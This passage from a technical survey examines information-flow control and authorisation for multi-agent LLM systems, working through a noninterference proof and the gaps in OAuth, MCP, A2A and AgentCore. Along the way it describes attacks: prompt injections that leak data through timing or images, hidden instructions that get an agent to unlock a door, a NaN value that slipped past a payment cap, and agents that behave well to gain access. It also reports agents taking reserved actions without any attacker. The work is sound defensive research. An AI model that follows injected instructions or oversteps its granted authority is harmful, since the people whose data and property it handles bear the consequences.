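| 4 | | The monitor allows the release | Empty |
| 5 | The agent sends March, and the monitor records it | | March |
| 6 | | The agent sends April, and the monitor records it | March, April |

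Each decision was correct given what the monitor had read, and the list was complete. To prevent the forbidden combination, the monitor has to read the record, decide, and update the record in one step that no other request can interrupt.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the same example with money. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Both requests are approved, which brings the team's spending to 11. The transfers come from different accounts, so a system that looks only for two changes to the same account sees no conflict. Requests that need a person's approval take longer, and other agents may use up the budget while that person is deciding.

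Handling all requests one at a time solves this but makes unrelated work wait. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, instead protects only the facts that a policy depends on. Requests for Ben would wait for each other but would not delay requests for Carl. These races also happen in practice. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 cases in which LLM agents overran a budget, and 11 of them fit the pattern of work delegated to several agents at once.

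Deciding requests one at a time isn't enough if messages can get lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two workers that may each make one payment. The first sends its payment, but the confirmation never arrives. The controller assumes that the payment failed and returns the allowance, which the second worker then spends in addition to its own. If the first payment then goes through, the workers have made three payments with permission for two. Zhu and Wang count an allowance as spent until there is proof that the action did not happen. The same rule would suit disclosures, because an average can't be taken back once Ben has read it, even if it arrives late.

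### Do agents notice dangerous combinations?

The company would depend less on lists if an agent could recognise that its answer would complete a dangerous combination. Patil and colleagues tested whether agents could do this in 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. No agent held enough information to reach the conclusion alone. A questioner, run by Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan of whom to ask for what, which makes the attack easier than usual.

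In the table, the first figure is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed to find the secret. The second is the share of harmless scenarios in which it found the answer.

| What the answering agents do | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also see a list of sensitive combinations and their own past answers | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
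| Also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| One agent votes several times, and any objection blocks the answer | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| All agents share their histories and vote, and any objection blocks the answer | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

A secret counts as protected even if the questioner failed through its own mistakes. With step-by-step reasoning, the questioner failed against Qwen in 31.1% of the sensitive scenarios and 31.1% of the harmless ones. The two rates were also equal for Gemini. So these agents probably withheld almost nothing on purpose.

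Access to their own past answers made little difference to Qwen and Gemini, as one would expect when other agents hold the other pieces, but GPT-5 did much better with it. The results don't show that the protection comes from sharing histories, because a single Qwen or Gemini agent that voted several times blocked more than agents with shared histories. With those two models, sharing histories allowed 9–13 percentage points more of the harmless answers. Across the three models, the questioner still found the secret in 10–14% of sensitive scenarios when agents shared histories, so sharing can't replace a monitor where the company needs a guarantee.

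*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also finds that outputs that are safe individually can reveal sensitive attributes when combined. Tallam cites an attack that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 company scenarios. Reid and colleagues add that the other side can learn from patterns of refusal as well as from answers, so checking each message only partly solves the problem.

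### Nobody can list every dangerous combination

The composition theorem requires a complete list of dangerous combinations of facts, which is not feasible to compile. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Ben may also know something from outside the company that completes a combination nobody inside would think of. The missing rule about reading and deleting shows that an author can overlook a pair even in a small benchmark.

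One approach is to limit how much an agent discloses rather than which items. In Zhu and Wang's work, a budget can cover disclosures to a particular recipient, and the running total in the calendar experiment worked this way. Kaptein and colleagues propose a limit on expected violations across all of an organisation's agents. Budgets work well when harm grows with the amount disclosed, but badly when two small pieces are enough to cause a leak, as with the averages or the two random bits. A limit of one item would prevent both leaks but make the agents nearly useless.

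Broad categories are more promising for preventing theft. A rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets an agent read any file but stops it from sending email once its context contains both untrusted text and sensitive data. It covers any number of files and messages. Muruaga needed only three to nine prohibited pairs for each set of tasks, plus up to eight longer sequences, because the list grows with the number of prohibited outcomes, not the number of tools. But broad categories block some harmless work, and they fail when the classification is wrong. In another of Muruaga's tests, the classifier counted a tool for stealing data as ordinary writing, so the rule against reading data and then sending it outside didn't apply.

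A company can also separate duties, so that no one person or agent holds all the pieces. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies this old principle to agents. Separating duties among people is expensive. Brewer and Nash prove that a conflict class with five companies requires at least five analysts if each file is to be readable by at least one of them. Extra agents cost much less, but the separation ends as soon as they report to the same orchestrator or answer the same person.

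None of these replies makes the list of dangerous facts complete, but a company doesn't need a complete list if it instead lists the combinations each task may use and refuses all others. Tallam suggests such policies, along with a record of which sources contributed to each result. If the company leaves out a combination by mistake, the result is a refusal that somebody will report, rather than a leak that may go unnoticed. This approach suits routine tasks with known sources better than open-ended research. It also can't account for what Ben already knows, so HR still has to compare each new average with those it has already published.

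## The assumptions of a multi-agent proof

The disclosure theorem for one agent doesn't apply to a team with a shared memory, so a theorem for teams needs other premises. These concern the software that connects the agents and the people who set it up. None of them has to concern how the agents behave, so the theorem can hold even if the agents are badly written, under an attacker's control, or working together to get the salary to Ben.

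### The model and the claim

A place is anything that can hold data, such as a document, an agent, a memory area or a person's inbox. As before, the label R(x) is the set of people who may receive what comes from x, but here every place has a label, and it never changes. For example, Ben's inbox has the label {Ben}. An agent's contents include its program, its context and its notes.

A run is a series of steps, and a fixed schedule determines which agent acts at each step. What the agent does depends only on its own contents. It can change those contents, ask to read from another place, or ask to send something there. The monitor allows data to flow from x to y only if

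R(y) ⊆ R(x),

which means that the destination's label is at least as strict as the origin's. Reading leaves no trace in the place an agent reads from, and sending produces no receipt.

A place is open if Ben is on its label and closed if he isn't. Data can never flow from a closed place to an open one, because a flow from x to y requires R(y) ⊆ R(x). If y is open, then Ben ∈ R(y), so Ben ∈ R(x) and x is open too.

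Suppose two runs start with data that differ only in closed places, for example in the salary of the head of sales. People type the same requests into open places in both runs, though Ben may base each request on the replies he has received so far. The claim is that after every step, each open place has the same contents in both runs. Ben's inbox is open, so he receives the same messages at the same steps whatever the salary is. In this model, his inbox is all he can observe.

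### The proof

The proof is by induction over the steps. The open places start with the same contents in both runs. Suppose they still match after t steps. The schedule then picks the same agent, a, in both runs.

1. If a is open, its contents are the same in both runs, so it attempts the same operation. The monitor compares the same labels and reaches the same decision. If a reads from a place, the rule requires that place to be open, so a reads the same text in both runs. If a sends something to an open place, the same message arrives there in both runs. If it sends something to a closed place, no other open place changes.
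2. If a is closed, it may do completely different things in the two runs. But the rule lets it send only to closed places, and its reads leave no trace, so every open place stays as it was.

Either way, the open places match after t + 1 steps, which completes the proof.

This way of proving noninterference is called unwinding. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a classic account of it. Unwinding replaces a claim about runs of any length with two conditions on single steps. The first, step consistency, requires that two states that look the same to an observer still look the same after the same step is taken from each. The second, local respect, requires that a step by an agent that is not allowed to influence the observer changes nothing the observer can see.

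McCullough's two machines leaked only when their outputs fed back into each other. Feedback is harmless here, because the rule constrains the connections instead of each machine's outputs. If data can travel around a loop, each label in the loop is a subset of the one before it, so all the labels are equal and the loop can't contain both a closed place and an open one.

The proof also covers people who pool what they receive. For Ben and Carl, a place counts as open if either of them is on its label, and the rest of the argument stays the same. Together they learn nothing from a file that neither may read, but they can combine a file that Ben may read with one that Carl may read.

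### Random outputs

To include the models' random choices in the proof, suppose each agent starts with an endless list of random numbers among its contents and takes the next one whenever it makes a random choice. Let ω stand for all these lists. Once ω is fixed, nothing random remains, so by the theorem

Out_Ben(D, q, ω) = Out_Ben(D′, q, ω) for every ω.

The same lists therefore lead to a given output for Ben under D and D′. If each list also has the same probability under D as under D′, then so does each output, which is the disclosure guarantee.

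The only new premise is that the random numbers don't depend on secret data. Closed agents may even know the open agents' numbers, because they can't send Ben anything he could combine with those numbers.

Garby and colleagues treat randomness the same way. Their interpreter receives the model's responses from an oracle, a function that fixes every answer in advance. They prove that drawing the oracle at random gives the same output probabilities as their definition of the language. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the two runs a shared random seed, which is enough for a model whose choices depend on neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses.

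### Six assumptions and what fails without them

1. Every channel between places goes through the monitor, including files, caches, logs and error messages. Otherwise, Ana's agent can save a salary in a temporary folder that Ben's agent also reads.
2. The labels on the original data are correct, and they survive every rewrite. In the model, an agent can't remove a label by rewriting, because everything it sends carries the agent's own label. Real software can lose the label when it exports a draft to an ordinary file or compacts a session.
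3. Each request and each inbox belongs to the right person. If Ben can log in as Ana, he can read an inbox with the label {Ana}, while the proof covers only what arrives in his own.
4. No label depends on secret data. If a message could automatically tighten another agent's label, Ben could learn about a salary from a missing note, as in the Asbestos example.
5. Schedules, refusals and response times don't depend on secret data. Otherwise, Ana's agent can keep a shared server busy only when the salary is above 100,000, and Ben can tell from the delay.
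6. Every deliberate release counts as an exception. If HR publishes the average pay, Ben receives different figures in the two runs, so the original claim is false.

A wrong label changes what the theorem protects, although the theorem remains true. If someone labels the salary file {Ana, Ben}, the theorem treats it as data Ben may read. The language model also needs a label. If the company trained it on HR files, the open agents already differ at the start of the two runs, and the induction fails at its first step.

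A refusal can leak information even when the monitor is right to refuse. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's tracking runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop lets the program try again, so an attacker can extract the whole secret one bit per attempt. In the theorem, a refusal reveals nothing because it depends only on fixed labels.

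Dongol gives an example in which only the timing of a message leaks information. An agent may send a reply only if its user has approved the exact text, and each approval covers one message. An attacker's email tells the model to send a private value before it sends the planned reply. If the value differs from the approved text, the monitor blocks the injected message and the reply goes out as planned. If the value matches, the monitor allows the injected message, which takes the place of the reply. The attacker receives the same text in both cases, but one step earlier if the value matches, and so learns whether the private value is the same as the reply.

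To allow for releases, let f(D) be the figures the company has decided to publish. The corrected claim compares only versions of the data with f(D) = f(D′). In the proof, a trusted program writes these figures, which are the same in both runs by assumption, to an open place at a fixed step. The program must calculate the figures from the original file. If it uses a copy that Ana's agents can edit, a compromised agent could replace every salary in the copy with that of the head of sales, and the published average would then equal that salary.

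The model also assumes a fixed set of places, whereas an orchestrator may start new workers during a task. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) makes the same assumption and so can't directly represent how the operating system Flume creates processes. The theorem can still cover new workers if each agent has its own supply of idle workers whose labels are at least as strict as the agent's. A shared supply would be a channel, because Ben's agents could notice when Ana's had used it up.

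### One agent for both Ana and Ben

A company might want a single persistent agent that remembers its work for everyone. The agent a needs R(a) ⊆ {Ana} to read the salary file for Ana and Ben ∈ R(a) to answer Ben, but no label satisfies both conditions.

| Label of the shared agent | Can it read the salary file? | Can it answer Ana? | Can it answer Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Ana} | Yes | Yes | No |
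| {Ana, Ben} | No | Yes | Yes |
| {Ben} | No | No | Yes |

Letting the label change during the run only postpones the problem. Under the context rule that *SPA* describes for Fides, the first question about salaries would leave the agent with the label {Ana}. *APPA* proves that reading more data cannot remove such a restriction. To send Ben anything from that context, the agent would need approval for the specific message or a trusted program that transforms the text.

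The company can instead split the agent in two, with the labels {Ana} and {Ben}. Both halves can run the same language model, as long as the company doesn't train it on their sessions. The halves can still share some learning if a third agent, with the label {Ana, Ben}, keeps notes on non-confidential work for both to read.

The other option is to reset the agent between users. For the proof, a reset agent counts as a new one, so nothing from Ana's session may remain when Ben's begins. Dongol likewise requires a new session to clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, not only the visible context. In Ana's case, that includes saved notes, cached answers, open connections and unfinished tasks. Resets must also happen at fixed times, or Ben could work out how long Ana's session took from his wait.

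Clearing only part of a system's state can be worse than clearing none of it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a monitor that records which agents and tools have passed data to each other. If the system cleared this record but kept the agents' contexts, an instruction from an earlier web search could still take effect, and the monitor would have no record of where it came from. SEAgent therefore clears both after every round and restores only the stored entries that the next request needs, along with a record of their origin.

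### Why the theorem does not cover actions

The theorem limits what Ben can learn, but not what the agents can do. A compromised agent with the label {Ana} could delete the salary file, and Ben's inbox would still be the same in both runs. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure in a simulated home. A third-party search agent had no access to the front door, but it had hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to open the door before each search. The lock agent complied, so the attack opened the door without revealing any secret.

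The label rule lets data flow from open places to closed ones, which makes such attacks possible. If Ben can edit a handbook page, he can plant an instruction that Ana's agent will read. The company could add a second set of labels for trust and forbid flows from untrusted places to trusted ones. But an agent that pays invoices has to use text that an attacker may have written.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a weaker condition called relative integrity, which compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in the data it reads. An agent that obeys an injected instruction to change the payee still satisfies this condition, because an ordinary invoice could have named the same payee. The weakness in that case lies in the plan, which accepts whatever payee an invoice names. An agent that obeys an injected instruction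 to make a second payment violates the condition, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice.

Leaks and unwanted actions can each occur without the other. An assistant tricked into sending someone the same calendar twice reveals nothing new, but it does something nobody asked for. In the EchoLeak attack, the assistant leaked data through the kind of image it normally includes in its answers, so the action itself was ordinary.

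Leaks and unauthorised actions also have to be ruled out together, because an attack can pass a separate test for each. Dongol analyses an attack on Secret Network, a system for confidential transactions. A server operator simulates a transfer without completing it and learns whether the sender's balance covers the amount. The attack passes a test for leaks because a completed transfer would reveal the same fact, and it passes a test for actions because a legitimate run without a completed transfer would also move no money. But no legitimate run both reveals the fact and moves no money. A stricter condition, relative robustness, requires the same legitimate runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects.

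A theorem about actions would claim that every completed action lies within authority that the user granted and has not withdrawn, and that no forbidden combination occurs. The monitor would need four more rules:

1. Authority can only narrow at each handoff, starting from a grant based on the user's own request.
2. The monitor checks whether the authority is still valid immediately before the action.
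3. The monitor decides on one action at a time and records each decision before the next.
4. The monitor refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. As in Muruaga's composition theorem, the list of combinations has to be complete.

Expiry times are a poor substitute for the second rule. An agent that performs v actions per second with a token that lasts T seconds can perform up to vT actions after the user withdraws permission. At 10 actions per second and a lifetime of five minutes, that is 3,000 actions. Tallam cites a proof by Parakhin that measuring the token's lifetime in operations instead of seconds limits this number to a fixed n, however fast the agent works. Revocation is more complicated when users share an agent. In Zhou and Zhang's VERA system, an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If both Ana and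 Carl have authorised the mailing agent, Ana's withdrawal should therefore not stop its work for Carl.

Rules about actions can also conflict with the disclosure theorem. A monitor that counts actions stores information about what closed agents have done, whereas one that only compares fixed labels needs no memory. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents share a limit of ten emails a day, and Ana's agent uses all ten only if the salary is above 100,000. When the monitor refuses an email from Ben's agent because the limit has been reached, Ben learns something about the salary. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* identifies a similar channel in Flume, which has a global set of capabilities that every process implicitly owns. The company can avoid the leak by reserving part of the limit for Ben's agents, so that Ana's agents cannot cause a refusal for Ben.

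### How published results compare

The theorem by Garby and colleagues covers every program in their language, including code that a model writes during the run. The language lets labels change, but it stops the program if a decision based on a secret would tighten the label on the conversation. Stopping can reveal some information, so the theorem allows Ben's output probabilities to differ between the two versions by at most the average probability that the program fails to finish. If the program always finishes, the difference is zero.

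This result doesn't carry over directly to a team because the language has only one conversation state. When a single program stops, the run ends and the observer learns little. In a team, the other agents keep running and could infer a salary by seeing which workers have stopped, much as in the larger version of the Asbestos leak. In the model above, the other agents can't observe which workers have stopped, because open agents never wait for closed ones.

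*IFC Inside* (2015) is closer to modelling a team of agents, since it proves noninterference for programs made up of several tasks, each with its own label. It leaves out the right to release data and describes the exact guarantee for systems with that right as an open research problem. Krohn and Tromer's proof for Flume also covers many processes.

Dongol's work on leaks covers agents that fix their plan before they read any untrusted text. Its main theorem is that injection causes no new kind of leak to an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, provided that at the first untrusted read the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call. "New" again means relative to an agent that never obeys injected instructions. The company needs no separate list of permitted releases, because whatever the plan could reveal without an injection counts as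 permitted.

That convenience weakens the guarantee. Suppose the plan lets an outsider submit one guess at a password and learn whether it is correct. An injection that reveals the whole password still counts as secure, because for any two passwords, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol notes that to limit what one query reveals, the reference agent's inputs must not depend on the secret. The work excludes systems of several agents, as well as agents whose model chooses every tool call.

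Ji and colleagues model several agents, but they prove only that SEAgent's memory adds no new way to attack the system. They assume that tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep their task only when hostile input prompts them to. The MasDrift experiments contradict the second assumption, since agents took reserved actions without any attacker. SEAgent also allows an action when no policy matches it, so a forgotten policy can lead to a leak. Under the label rule, by contrast, the monitor refuses everything that the labels don't permit. No attack in the benchmarks succeeded against SEAgent, but this is little evidence of how it would handle attacks that its policies don't describe.

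*SafeFlow* departs furthest from the theorem's assumptions. It gives every agent, user and item a single number for both trust and secrecy, with lower numbers meaning more trusted and more secret. A user may read any item with an equal or higher number. Ana and Ben therefore can't both have private notes at their own levels, because one can always read the other's. The system also can't represent data that is both secret and untrusted, such as a confidential email from a stranger.

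The levels in *SafeFlow* also change during a run, because a verifier based on a language model adjusts them, and an agent that behaves well can gain access to more sensitive data. With the suggested threshold of 0.98 and a weight of one for every operation, 49 clean operations in a row are enough for a promotion, so a compromised agent could behave well until then. When agents compete for a shared resource, a scheduler considers how urgent each task is and how long it will take, so one agent's secret work can affect how long another waits. *SafeFlow* supports this design with tests but does not prove a noninterference theorem for it.

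*APPA* proves that every release that breaks a label rule requires an approval for that exact call, and that the model can't forge one. The paper states that this isn't general noninterference, and it excludes timing.

| Work | What it proves | Several agents at once? | What sets the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | Noninterference, apart from failure to finish | No | The program |
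| *IFC Inside* | Noninterference without release rights | Yes, as tasks | The tasks |
| Krohn and Tromer | Noninterference without hardware timing | Yes, as processes | Each process, by explicit request |
| Dongol | Injection adds no new kind of leak | No | No labels, since the monitor withdraws tools |
| Ji and colleagues | The memory adds no new way to attack | Yes | A language model, with manual checks |
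| *APPA* | No release against the rules without approval | Parent and child agents | Declarations for each tool |
| *SafeFlow* | No noninterference theorem | Yes | A language model and past behaviour |

### Which assumptions engineers can check

A company has to check the assumptions behind the disclosure guarantee, because it can't confirm the guarantee by watching what its agents send. Pandey and colleagues show that a safe agent and a leaky one can produce the same output.

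Engineers can check several of these assumptions directly. Network rules can force all traffic through the monitor, and a program can search for connections that bypass it. The subset test takes a few lines of code, which engineers can prove correct if they trust the compiler and the hardware. Cryptographic signatures can tie a request to its user through every handoff.

They can also test single steps. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) applied automatically generated tests to a simple machine that tracks secret data, and found that testing the unwinding conditions was much more effective than testing noninterference over whole runs. The company's test would put its system in two states that agree on every open place, run one step in each, and compare the open places again. If those places now differ, the engineers know which step caused the leak.

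Timing is harder to check. The company can deliver Ben's replies at fixed times and measure whether his wait changes when testers change a salary. These measurements can reveal a leak, but they can't rule out a subtler one.

The remaining assumptions depend on human judgement. Someone has to decide who may see the pay review, which figures HR may publish, which combinations are dangerous and what Ana meant by her request. Zhou and Zhang list what each type of access control for agents depends on, including some assumptions of this kind, such as accurate labels and rules that match the company's intent. A test can show that the monitor enforces the label {Ana, Ben} on a file, but not that Ben should have been on it. Such a mistake is hard to notice later because the monitor works correctly and nobody gets an error message.

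## What current frameworks and standards enforce

The standards and products that companies use for agents in late 2026 mostly deal with identity and permissions. They do much less to control where data goes after an agent reads it, and they leave companies to handle forbidden combinations almost entirely themselves.

### What a token records about a chain of agents

Most of these systems build on OAuth, a standard that lets a program reach a user's data with an access token instead of the user's password. Under RFC 8693, the token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, an agent can exchange the token it received for a new one for the next service. The new token can list the user, the current agent and any agents that acted before it.

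Suppose Ana asks the mailing agent for a summary of the pay review, and the mailing agent asks the retrieval agent for the figures. The token that reaches the file store could then contain:

- User: Ana
- Current actor: retrieval agent
- Earlier actor: mailing agent

Under the standard, an access decision may depend only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the file store must not base its decision on the mailing agent. Ana and the retrieval agent are both allowed to read the salary file, so the store releases it, and the retrieval agent can pass it on. Under the intersection rule, the store would have refused, because the mailing agent is allowed to read only the handbook.

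The server that issues the tokens can prevent this by leaving the salary file out of the new token's list of permissions, called its scope. The standard suggests limiting the scope, but it doesn't forbid a new token from having a wider scope than the old one. It also has no field for listing pairs of actions that must not occur together. A request that names two scopes and two services asks for both scopes at both services.

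The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, hosts several drafts, all works in progress, that address parts of this. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain of actors across successive token exchanges. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. An April version on the IETF's site also sets out when the history of earlier actors becomes authoritative, which might let the file store take the mailing agent into account. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes one way to represent delegated actors across several kinds of token. Another IETF draft applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. Even a perfect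 record of the chain would show only which actors handled a request, not what they learned from it or saved.

The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage, and has so far raised some of the right questions without telling companies what to build. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible NIST project, ask how to handle delegation and how to decide whether a user may see a response that an agent has assembled from several sources, which is the problem with Ben's two averages. The project would explore how to track data flows, but would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of the comments and still invites more on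 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper wrote "AI".)

### Connecting agents to tools and to each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Its July 2026 specification, *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional, but a server that uses it must require a token with every request and check that the token is meant for that server. A companion document, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), forbids servers from passing on tokens they receive. A server that needs data from another service must get a separate token. A token for the handbook server therefore can't be used to access the salary server, even if an attacker controls the agent.

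Permissions at a single server can grow, however. If a token doesn't cover an operation, the server should list the scopes that the operation needs, and the agent should request a new token with

S_new = S_old ∪ S_needed.

The agent can't widen its own authority, because the authorisation server has to issue the token. But if Ana's agent needs to read files for one task and edit them for the next, it ends up with a token that allows both. This is convenient for Ana, but the agent's permissions accumulate across tasks instead of shrinking to fit each one.

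Binding each token to one server also makes combinations of operations harder to control. The file server handles the request to read the salary file, the mail server handles the request to send a message, and neither has a record of the other's operation.

Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and others, who found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and others also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

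Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. An early version of its specification already required the receiving agent to authenticate every request, but left the sender to obtain its credentials outside the protocol. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, requires an authorisation check on every operation, but lets each agent's developers decide what the check consists of. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) goes through this version section by section, partly to promote AGNTCY's own identity service.

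An A2A agent can also pause during a task to ask for authorisation. If it is working for another agent, that agent can pause too, and so on until the request reaches a person. The mailing agent could use this to ask Ana before it writes to an outsider. But the protocol doesn't define what her approval covers, how long it lasts or how she can withdraw it. Under the current working draft, an agent must not assume the approval extends to later messages in the same task, unless something outside the protocol establishes that it does.

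A monitor between two A2A agents also can't simply look up "send email" in a policy, because a request has no field that names the operation. The mailing agent infers the operation from ordinary text. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow what the sender may already request, since otherwise any agent could gain authority by declaring it. AGNTCY's own service avoids the problem by checking calls to named tools. It applies the current policy at each call, so a policy change can take effect before the agent's token expires.

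### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the model and its tools. In their gap analysis, Dantuluri and Sundi examine four threats to such systems. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the surrounding software still confines the agent to the authority it received. Their employer sells LLM Shield, a product meant to fill the gaps they describe, so they have an interest in finding such gaps.

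A default runtime built to represent common practice gives all agents the same broad token and lets the model decide whether to allow an action. All four attacks against it succeeded, which was inevitable because the attacker controlled the model making those decisions.

The evidence on real frameworks is more useful, though uneven. For LangGraph, Dantuluri and Sundi ran a real program with a scripted agent in place of the model and checked whether forbidden tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. MCP is a protocol, not a framework, so they analysed its specification.

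| Threat | What the attacker does | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Plants text that makes an agent misuse authority it holds | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Token theft | Copies a token and uses it elsewhere | Not prevented | Partly prevented |
| Privilege escalation | Plants text that makes an agent use permissions its task doesn't need | Not prevented | Not prevented |
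| Compromised subagent | Takes over an agent that holds too much authority | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The three frameworks also met none of eight requirements, such as narrowing authority at each handoff, passing on revocations and making decisions outside the model. MCP met some of them in part. Two tables in the paper are inconsistent on whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and audit logs, so those entries deserve little weight. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and a developer can add one.

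Dantuluri and Sundi propose a broker, written in about 160 lines of Python, that issues a narrower token at each handoff, ties it to the receiving agent, and checks every tool call. The broker blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds. A stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity, so the design depends on protecting those identities. They haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks, tested it with a live model, or released the code.

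The broker blocks the confused deputy only when the token excludes the requested action. It can't stop the attack if the token is too broad, and the tests of DelegateGuard showed the same limit for its grants. None of the eight requirements restricts where data may go after an authorised read. Dantuluri and Sundi treat that as a separate, complementary problem for systems such as Fides and CaMeL to solve.

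Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, came to a similar conclusion about single agents by auditing the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them have a capability gate, which determines the tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether a policy allows a particular call with its values. An agent with an email tool could therefore write to any correctly formatted address.

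To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic replaced the model's output with a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call on a simulated payment system, and a companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex. The study's own monitor, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list the operator had written in advance. ScopeGate also caps amounts and blocks any tool not listed in its policy.

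None of 48 prepared attempts to get around the current version of ScopeGate succeeded. One of them had worked against an earlier version, which refused amounts above the cap. It gave the amount as NaN ("not a number"), which isn't greater than any cap, so the payment went through. The current version accepts only ordinary numbers within the permitted range. A model that could adapt to the refusals then made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and all failed. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 harmless calls in one test, but 10 calls are too few to show how much ordinary work it would block.

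Whether this gap causes harm depends partly on the model. A companion test exposed 27 models to planted instructions that looked like part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of cases on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Rates varied widely within each group, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the action. The averages are still a concern when a strong model leads a team of cheaper workers, since the workers often make the tool calls.

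### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a design in which the data sources enforce the user's permissions, so the agent doesn't have to. In its example, employees in sales and finance share one agent, and each department may see only its own customer records.

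1. An employee logs in, and the login service puts the employee's department into a signed token.
2. AgentCore checks the token before any of the agent's code runs.
3. The agent trades the token for temporary database credentials that carry the same department.
4. The database's access rules compare that department with the one the records belong to, and refuse any request that doesn't match.

The agent's own account has no access to the database. A prompt injection that changes the agent's query still can't change the department in a signed token. For this database, AWS has therefore secured the check on each retrieval and the identity that check uses, without trusting the model or the agent's code.

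The other two data sources in the example have weaker protection. When the agent searches documents, its own code adds the department filter, so a compromised agent could leave it out. AWS recommends separate document collections for stricter isolation. For the sales software Salesforce, AgentCore exchanges the employee's token for a Salesforce token, and Salesforce applies its own access rules. But the setup supplies no token for the acting agent, so under RFC 8693 the exchange can only produce impersonation, and the new token doesn't show Salesforce that an agent is involved. AgentCore's token exchange can also produce tokens that identify both the employee and the agent, as AWS announced in April 2026.

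AgentCore also offers a memory that several agents can share. In August 2026, AWS added rules that tie access to the logged-in user. AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* explains that a gateway compares the user in the token with the fields of each request. A rule can, for example, let people read only the notes stored under their own name, so Ben's agent can't load a salary that Ana's agent saved under hers. The company using AgentCore has to write these rules and switch on enforcement, because the gateway can also run in a mode that only logs violations. The rules don't cover operations that create, change or delete many records at once, which the company can only allow or forbid as a whole.

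This protects private notes but not shared ones. If the company sets up a memory area that all staff may read, the leak from the running example returns. Ana's agent can save a salary there, and the gateway will release it to Ben's agent, because the gateway checks who is asking and the area requested, not which files a note came from. The company could record a label in the note's metadata, which the rules can examine, but its own software would have to compute that label from everything the agent had read.

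### Assumptions and mechanisms

The table compares the assumptions of a multi-agent proof with what these standards and products provide once a company has configured them. It covers systems in which one company runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents work across organisations, the controls move progressively beyond the deploying company's reach.

| Assumption | Mechanism in practice | Status |
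|---|---|---|
| Each retrieval respects the user's permissions | AgentCore's database credentials | Enforced |
| Each request carries the right user's identity | Signed tokens, but no common rules for chains of agents | Partly enforced |
| Every channel goes through a monitor | Checks on MCP servers, A2A operations and AgentCore's memory, but not on every file, cache or log | Partly enforced |
| Labels are correct and survive every rewrite | None | Left to the deployer |
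| Labels don't depend on secret data | None | Left to the deployer |
| Timing and refusals don't depend on secret data | None | Left to the deployer |
| Somebody authorises each deliberate release | A2A's pause for approval, without a definition of what the approval covers | Partly enforced |
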